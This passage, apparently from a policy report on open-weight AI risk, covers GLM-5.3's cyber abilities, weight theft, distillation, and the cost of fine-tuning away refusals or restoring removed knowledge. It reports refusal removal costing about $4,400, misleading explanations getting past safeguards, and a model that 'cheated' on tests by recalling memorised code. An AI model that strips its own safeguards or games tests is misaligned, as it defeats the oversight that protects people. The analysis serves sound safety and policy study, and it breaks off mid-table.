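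After release, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or cut off users. As AISI points out, the developer also can't repair the model's safeguards or withdraw it. These losses are permanent because anyone can pass on copies. In early September 2026, Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. Many were probably repeated or automated, but deleting the page would not have removed the copies people already had. The licence can also make a release permanent in law. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

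A company cannot keep a capability from spreading just by guarding its own weights, because another company with a large cluster may train a model with the same capability and publish the weights. The wait for outsiders then depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave both kinds of model the same tests, looked for pairs with similar results, and counted the months between their release dates. One set of tests had 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally need a specialist with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The other tests were long simulated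 attacks such as The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network.

CAISI made its own estimates for GLM-5.2 with a different method, item response theory (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). This method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it would solve the task about 9 per cent of the time.

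| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short exercises | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

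Overall, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the lag in general ability has been four months, which is at the lower end of AISI's new range.

The evidence that the lag has narrowed is fairly thin, because AISI based its new range on two models. One result also falls outside that range, since DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months in the simulated attack. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it came out. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Its results cover only cyber skills, and it warns against applying them to other risks, such as biology.

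A lag in months also does not measure the difference in ability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on the GPQA-Diamond science test, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. GPQA-Diamond is public and both models are close to its ceiling, whereas CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot tune their models to it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own software tests.

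CAISI switched off the closed models' separate filters for these capability tests, but the public gets the models with the filters on. An attacker whom the filters would stop may first be able to use a capability through an open model, months after closed models had it. AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws.

### The release of GLM-5.3

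Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next open-weight model to take the lead. Moonshot opened its service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

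K3 was much weaker on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The most severe result is running code of the attacker's choosing, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and K3 on none.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections. During that time, selected security firms could use the model in controlled environments. Axios also reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, though Z.ai's page for the model says that its cyber ability grew faster than the company expected.

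In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was level with the leading US models at finding flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into attacks. It scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests the first skill, compared with 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests the second, the models had six hours for each of 869 tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 130, Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

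Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for a news agency, report that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the screening and monitoring, and can also remove the trained refusals. The two-week hold therefore delayed the loss of control but did not prevent it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

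CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after the weights were public. It found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind the leading US systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. The assessment could help defenders prepare, but it came too late to influence the decision to release the weights. The two institutes had reported on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, though only on a small set of tests.

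Anthropic's results followed on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to a limited group. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7 per cent). The test cannot show which model is better, because the difference is 1.5 percentage points and the margin of error would be about 4.6 points either way even if all the attempts were independent. The real margin is wider, because each model tried the same few flaws many times, and attempts at one flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

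In a harder internal test, the models had to take full control of a program. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 did so in 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos scored 6 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also found that the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash needed 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of its own work to combine known flaws into a working attack.

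GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview on these tests and still be four months behind, because Mythos Preview was more than four months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and US companies had since released stronger models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells access to closed models, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company is considering a stock-market listing while calling for regulation. Anthropic also designed the internal test and ran both models. CAISI's assessment supports the claim that GLM-5.3 leads the open models. Anthropic's other main finding is that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts and never worked on the protected Claude models. That finding still needs independent confirmation.

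The security company Irregular published another set of tests in October. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model had to plan and carry out 13 attacks on simulated networks, each with several interdependent stages. It completed three of them at least once, more than any open-weight model Irregular had tested before, and refused none. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that two leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. Reuters identifies the model that completed 9 of 10 as GPT-6 Astra and cautions that the tests were not identical. Even so, the gap looks much wider here than on ExploitBench, where the model starts from a known flaw and works on a single program.

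Irregular also planted flaws in public software to see whether GLM-5.3 could find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code from training. A model that remembers the correct version can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous, so it may do worse on private software it has never seen. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models.

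### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have benefits that a closed service cannot fully match. According to AISI, an organisation can run the model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, pay only for the computation, and keep using the same version even if the developer changes or retires it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires access to the weights.

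Z.ai also argued for open defence when it launched GLM-5.3. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos, whose developers decide which defenders get help.

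This argument has some support. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. Security teams often have to examine working attack code, and a filter may not be able to distinguish their requests from an attacker's. A team with its own copy of the weights can continue the work.

Restricted access has helped defenders too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Publishing a model gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day. Defenders then have to fix every important flaw and get the fixes installed, while an attacker needs only one system that is still vulnerable. But a small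 company or volunteer software project outside Glasswing benefits little from the head start unless the vulnerabilities found include some in its own software.

A developer can offer both kinds of help by giving defenders early access and publishing the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, but its two-week delay gave defenders little time to find flaws, write fixes and install them on millions of machines. A longer delay would give defenders more time and do little harm to users of open models, who could keep using the previous version. Most of the benefits AISI describes don't require a model to be good at hacking. A hospital that wants to keep its records private needs a model it can run itself, but not necessarily one that can break into browsers. However, developers may find it hard to separate these benefits from hacking ability, because strong general programming skills are useful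 for both.

Evidence of harm from open-weight models in real attacks is less clear than the test results. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. However, "open-source" may describe only the software that directs the agents, not the model.

### Theft

A thief gets the same file that a publisher would give away, but can take it from the best closed model without waiting for an open one to catch up. The cost is that of the break-in. RAND researchers Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in software. They defined five security levels by the strongest attack that each should withstand:

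| Security level | Attack it should withstand | Attacker's resources, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
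| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

At security level 3, a developer should be able to keep out a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching level 5 would take years of work and help from government security agencies. Stealing a model can be much cheaper than training one, even for an attacker who could afford the cluster. A $10 million operation would cost less than the estimated $18 million spent on pre-training GLM-5, and the leading closed models presumably cost far more to train.

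The size of the weights alone does little to prevent theft, because an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can send GLM-5's 744 GB in 99 minutes. But a server that answers users only needs to send out text. At about four bytes per token, the eight-GPU server's highest ideal output of 13,000 tokens per second is 52 kilobytes per second. If the network capped outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief would need 166 days to send the weights out, or half that after compressing them to 4 bits, which would give the security team months to notice.

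The limit has to cover the whole data centre, since a hundred such servers could send the file in less than two days. A thief could also hide the weights in a large service's normal traffic. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day sends out about 400 GB of text, and a thief who could disguise the weights as 1 per cent of that would need about six months to send the whole file. Real services also send images, backups and software, so their limits have to be looser. A limit on network traffic also would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, and the whole file fits on a single consumer drive.

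Theft is about as hard to undo as publication, and because the thief only copies the weights, the owner may never notice. But the harm may spread less, because a government or criminal group has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself. If the thief posts the weights online, the result is the same as publication. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them.

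If an equally capable open-weight model will be released in four months, stealing a closed model gains an attacker only those four months. That might be enough for a government at war or a gang with a specific target, but other criminals could reasonably wait for the open model. Theft gains an attacker more time if the leading closed models have abilities that open models take much longer to match, as Irregular's results for long attacks suggest.

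### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who cannot get the weights may still be able to query the model and, with enough answers, distil some of its abilities into their own model. This probably transfers more of the model's reasoning than its knowledge, as with DeepSeek's R1. A customer of a closed service has less to learn from than R1's developer had, because the service usually provides only finished text, without the probabilities of other tokens and often without the full reasoning.

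In February 2026, Anthropic described large-scale copying of this kind. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that they were after its strongest skills, including programming, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic competes with these developers, and outsiders cannot check its account without the company's records.

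Collecting that many answers and training on them would take far less money and compute than pre-training. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. At $8 per million tokens, roughly the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they would cost about $256,000. Training a model of GLM-5's size on them once would take 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/890 of GLM-5's pre-training compute. A cluster that could pre-train GLM-5 in three months could do this in two and a half hours.

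The cost is low only if the copier already has a strong model to train. That model can learn from the answers how to plan a task or when to check its work, but 32 billion tokens cannot replace the 28.5 trillion from which GLM-5 learned about the world. Copying therefore helps a company with a large cluster catch up much more than it helps an outsider without one. But an outsider who starts from a published model needs only the hardware for the additional training.

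Outsiders also find it hard to prove that a model is a copy. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. Similar scores would not prove copying, since two developers can reach the same level independently. Anthropic's February account did not name Z.ai.

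The developer of a closed model can stop further copying by closing accounts and blocking suspicious customers, but it cannot recover answers that a competitor has already saved or remove what the competitor's model has learned from them. The competitor can also leave refusals out of its training data, so its model may lack the closed model's safeguards. However, if the closed model refuses to write attacks, the competitor doesn't get the best examples of how to write them. It would have to rely on general skill at programming and planning carrying over to hacking, which seems to happen at least in part.

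A model can also learn to hack without copying another model's answers. A program can check whether an attack worked, so a developer can reward successful attempts in reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 improved after practice on cyber tasks. Even if closed developers stopped anyone from copying their models' answers, a company with a good base model and enough practice tasks could keep improving that model this way and publish the result.

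## What it costs to change a finished model

Whoever has a model's weights can also train them further, even if they could never have made the model themselves. Altering a model usually takes more hardware than running it and far less than creating it. How much depends on what the person wants to change:

- They may want to remove a refusal. The model can already do something harmful, but its developer trained it to decline.
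- They may want to draw out a skill the model half has. It succeeds now and then, and further training makes it succeed more often.
- They may want to teach a skill the model lacks, which means supplying knowledge or practice that its original training left out.

The cost normally rises from the top of this list to the bottom.

### Little computation, a lot of memory

Fine-tuning compute follows the same formula as pre-training, 6 × N × D, but D, the number of training tokens, is far smaller. Fine-tuning GLM-5 on 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/1,425,000 of the pre-training compute. At the useful speed assumed earlier, an eight-GPU server would finish the arithmetic in 25 minutes. So few examples can be enough because pre-training has already covered the language and the subject, and the examples only have to change how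 the model uses what it learned.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Running a model takes one byte per weight at 8 bits. In ordinary training, the software keeps about 16 bytes for each weight:

- 2 bytes for the copy of the weight used in the calculations
- 4 bytes for a more exact copy, because each change is so small that rounding would often erase it
- 2 bytes for the change the software has just calculated
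- 8 bytes for two running averages of earlier changes, which steady the training

For all 744 billion of GLM-5's weights, this comes to 11.9 terabytes, 16 times the memory needed to run the model at 8 bits. A developer would need 11 servers with eight H200s each just to hold this data, plus more memory for the intermediate results from the forward pass.

A popular method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. For example, a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 contains 64 million weights. LoRA adds two narrow grids, one of 8,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,000, which together contain 256,000 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. Multiplying the two narrow grids gives a full-sized grid of changes. After training, the owner can add these changes to the original weights, so the altered model is no larger or slower than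 before.

If the added weights come to 0.4 per cent of GLM-5's total, they and the data needed to train them take up about 48 GB of memory. With the fixed weights stored at 8 bits, training needs 792 GB plus space for the intermediate results, and one H200 server has 1,128 GB. The computation also falls by about a third, from six operations per token for each active weight to four, because the software no longer calculates changes to the fixed weights, though it still has to carry the error backwards through them.

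With the same method, a gaming card can train smaller models. A 30-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at 4 bits, and the added weights would take another 2 GB, which leaves 14 GB free on an RTX 5090. Ordinary training of the same model would take 480 GB, or 15 such cards. However, a machine with just enough memory to run a model can't train it, even with this method.

LoRA's narrow grids can express only a limited range of changes. They are better suited to changing a model's style or behaviour than to adding a large body of new facts.

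### The refusals of GLM-5.3

A model learns to refuse in post-training, and the refusals are part of its weights. In tests that Fasano and colleagues published in September 2026, Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about those tests, reports that this took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, and that Anthropic estimated an experienced team would need only about 600 GPU-hours. Anthropic's team had never used the method before, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*.

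| | Anthropic's team | Experienced team (Anthropic's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2,200 | 600 |
| Cost | $4,400 | $1,200 |
| Time on one eight-GPU server (arithmetic) | 11.5 days | 3.1 days |
| Share of pre-training compute (arithmetic) | 1/2,160 | 1/7,900 |

The last row compares these hours with the 4.75 million GPU-hours calculated earlier for pre-training GLM-5. The comparison assumes that GLM-5.3's base took about as much pre-training as GLM-5 and that the GPUs are equally fast.

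Even 600 GPU-hours is far more than the roughly three calculated for the 20-million-token example. Failed attempts and testing presumably used much of the difference, which would also explain why experience should save so much compute.

GLM-5.3 originally refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests. ITmedia reports that after the change it refused about 3, 2 and 12 per cent on three standard sets of such requests. Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of 6 per cent, close to the average of the three, and 14 per cent for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. The altered model did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few per cent on some cyber tests. In a simulated attack, it went along with the harmful task in all 50 attempts. With only 50 attempts, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, but an attacker who was refused could ask again.

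Anthropic's figures work out to $2 per GPU-hour. At the $3.79 rental price that Tom's Hardware found, 2,200 GPU-hours would cost about $8,300, almost the same as its estimate for generating 100 million tokens with the model. A group that can afford one large job on a rented server can therefore also afford to alter the model, and it only has to pay for the alteration once.

Most people would not have to pay to change a model, because they could download one that someone else has already modified. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered in this way, up from about 600 in 2024. That count includes models of every size and quality. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI that the work once took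 a senior employee at a leading lab, and that now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. That can only be true of small models, since GLM-5.3 takes 372 GB even at 4 bits.

Schwartz also named legitimate uses for these models, such as security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, suggested that police could use one to simulate a possible attack.

For some cyber tasks, there are few safeguards to remove. The unaltered GLM-5.3 complied with 64 per cent of Anthropic's simulated attempts when the request included a misleading explanation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, although the model seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

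Removing a model's refusals gives users access to what it can already do but does not add capabilities, so a model that could not break into a browser before the change still cannot afterward.

### Strengthening a weak skill and teaching a new one

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a skill only if the model sometimes succeeds, because training needs a success to reward. In one stage of its post-training, GLM-5 generated 32 attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 81 per cent. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.3 per cent, and nearly all the computation is wasted. The trainer can start with easier problems and work up to harder ones, but someone also has to build the easier problems.

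The compute needed depends on how long the attempts are and how often the model practises. Suppose a group trains GLM-5 on 1,000 hacking exercises. The model goes through the set 20 times and makes 32 attempts at each exercise on every pass. If each attempt is 75,000 tokens long, the model writes 48 billion tokens in total. At 8 × N per token, writing them and training on them takes 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/445 of the pre-training compute. An eight-GPU server would need at least 56 days.

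If the model never succeeds because it lacks the knowledge, it first has to learn from new text. Training GLM-5 on 100 billion tokens of specialist writing would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 87 days on the same server. LoRA is least suitable for this kind of training, so the group might need the 11 servers that ordinary training requires. The group would still have to train the model afterwards to apply what it had read.

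These amounts are invented, and the order of costs can change. A group with 10,000 excellent examples of a skill could draw it out of a model for much less than Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3's refusals, though getting the examples is the hard part.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI used further training to try to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes this test. It assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $3.79 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys about 264,000 GPU-hours, 120 times as many as Anthropic used on GLM-5.3's refusals.

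OpenAI first made a version of the model that refused almost nothing, without reducing its general ability. For biology, the company then trained the model to answer expert questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the player breaks into a program or cracks a code to find hidden text. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

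The main comparison was with o3, which was one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both areas. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that biologists rarely write down | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
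| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | better, as was the original gpt-oss |
| Long answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Professional hacking challenges | worse | not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | both failed unless given hints | not tested |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

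The biology scores rose a lot during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing, rather than to the model learning more biology. The released gpt-oss had scored zero on the questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though OpenAI had created extra training data for that skill.

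In cybersecurity the improvement was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser did not help, because the model ignored it in 74 per cent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI also trained it on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, but this did not help.

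Using extra inference to answer biology questions many times and take the most common answer made no difference. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code on a private machine could fail that often without consequence, but someone trying to stay hidden in a live network could not.

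OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released the model, judging that it added little to the risk from open-weight models already available.

Few attackers could match OpenAI's training software, which makes the result fairly strong evidence about gpt-oss. But it isn't an upper limit on what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and that better tools around the model might have helped. They also did no further pre-training. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because those models got no extra training. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, since it wanted to release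 the model.

The result is much weaker evidence about today's models. If gpt-oss failed because it was a poor agent, the same training might achieve more with a model that can already work for hours without losing track of its task. Wallace and colleagues warned that small open-weight models could reach High if progress continued. Less than a year later, OpenAI was treating even Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, as High in both areas.

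### What post-training added to GLM-5.3

Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. Its page for *GLM-5.3* reports a higher ExploitBench score of 54.4 and a 50 per cent improvement on the company's own coding test. At launch, Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified these results. Vonk reports that CAISI later measured 61.1 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The two scores are not directly comparable, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, but CAISI's result makes it unlikely that Z.ai exaggerated much.

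GLM-5.3 succeeded four times on Anthropic's harder test and GLM-5.2 never did. This supports the same conclusion but is weak evidence by itself, because if two equally good models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about one time in eight.

A larger model may lack these skills without the right training. Kimi K3 is about three times the size of GLM-5.3, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3*. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that K3 scored zero on the test where GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent.

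An outsider probably could not have turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars. "Post-training" refers only to when the training happens, and it can take a lot of compute. Z.ai "substantially scaled" it, according to the caption to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026). If this training took a tenth as much compute as GLM-5's pre-training, it used 475,000 GPU-hours, over 200 times what Anthropic needed to remove the refusals. The true share could be smaller or, as xAI's reported spending on Grok 4 suggests, much larger.

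Computation was only part of the expense. Axios reported that the model was trained in controlled environments. Someone had to build these, each with software for the model to attack and a reliable way to check the result. Z.ai also had staff who had already trained several versions of the model and knew what tended to go wrong.

Once Z.ai published the weights, however, nobody else had to repeat any of this work. OpenAI's study assumed that the attacker would have to add the dangerous skill. Z.ai had already added it to GLM-5.3, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals or download a copy from someone who has already removed them.

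### Who can make an open-weight model dangerous

The claim that anyone can make an open-weight model dangerous is close to true for models that already have a dangerous skill, unless developers find a way to make released models resist such changes. The person needs a copy without refusals, which may be free, and a machine to run it on. The machine needed for GLM-5.3 is too expensive for casual users, but a criminal group with a few thousand dollars could afford it.

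The claim is much less plausible when the model lacks the skill. OpenAI had expert staff, its own training software and far more money than most criminals, but it still could not make gpt-oss noticeably better at hacking. Someone with fewer resources would probably have done no better with the same model. A stronger base model makes the job easier, so this protection weakens as stronger models are released. GLM-5.2 could already complete about a third of the steps in AISI's simulated network attack, so a group starting from it would have many partial successes to build on.

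Suitable data may be easier to find in cybersecurity than in biology, because software can score a model's attempts and anyone can download old programs with known flaws for it to practise on. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

Adding more biology text might not help much either. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by restoring the missing text. But they think further pre-training could help, particularly if it included the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

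All these biology tests use written questions, and a model that answers them well may still give advice that fails in a laboratory. Someone would have to carry out experiments to train the model on real results. Each experiment can take days or weeks, so a group could not give the model the thousands of practice attempts that are routine in training for cyber tasks.

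## Whether a released model can be made to resist change

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop people from training the model further, but it may be able to make adding or restoring a hazardous skill take more compute. The aim is to bring that compute close to the amount needed to train a new model. An attacker who wanted the skill would then save almost no compute by starting from the published weights, while other users would still get the model's other abilities for free.

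Fine-tuning a model takes as much computation per token as pre-training it, so one can compare the two by counting tokens. If a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens regains a skill after 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, restoring the skill takes a millionth of the pre-training compute.

### Keeping knowledge out, removing it and blocking its return

Data filtering leaves hazardous documents out of the pre-training text. It should work because a model has to learn specialist facts from its training data. An attacker who wants to teach the model those facts has to find suitable documents and pay for the training that the model missed.

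Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, and takes far less compute than a new pre-training run. A common method called RMU trains the model further so that the values it computes internally are pushed towards random ones when it processes text about the hazardous subject, but stay the same for other text. Often this seems only to disrupt the model's use of knowledge that is still in the weights, so an attacker may not have to teach the subject from the beginning, as they would if the knowledge had been erased.

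*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a test of 11 altered versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After a modest amount of retraining, two versions that had remained useful regained 27 and 30 percentage points on questions about hazardous biology and hacking. The versions that regained little had also lost much of their general ability. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the knowledge eventually returned with every unlearning method, and the methods differed only in how long that took.

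*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more durable result. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. An attacker would therefore have had to supply most of the missing facts, though the test was small.

Other methods train the model to resist later fine-tuning. The developer simulates an attack during training, then adjusts the weights so that the model still cannot do the hazardous task. If this works, an attacker's first changes to the weights bring little progress. But the developer can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker may train for longer or in a different way. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for open-weight models, papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights) or more, while outside testers find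 that the best defences last several hundred.

### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to measure how much protection data filtering gives. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in how much text related to biological threats the team had removed from the training data.

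To build the filter, the team used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. For a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

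The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version of the test, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

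The team then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pre-training. The test ended at 305 million tokens, which *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes as about the most it takes to restore the lost performance. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of hazardous text.

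Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied to them. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document with a search tool may not need the model to read it. That is fair for a single fact, but a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine their contents could still save an attacker a lot of work.

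In a University of Oxford statement, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that 300 million tokens is not very much and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more.

### What 300 million tokens cost

The table compares fine-tuning on 300 million tokens with pre-training for three models. It uses the same useful speed per GPU as before and the rental price of $3.79 per hour.

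| Model | Active parameters | Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | Pre-training | Fine-tuning as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
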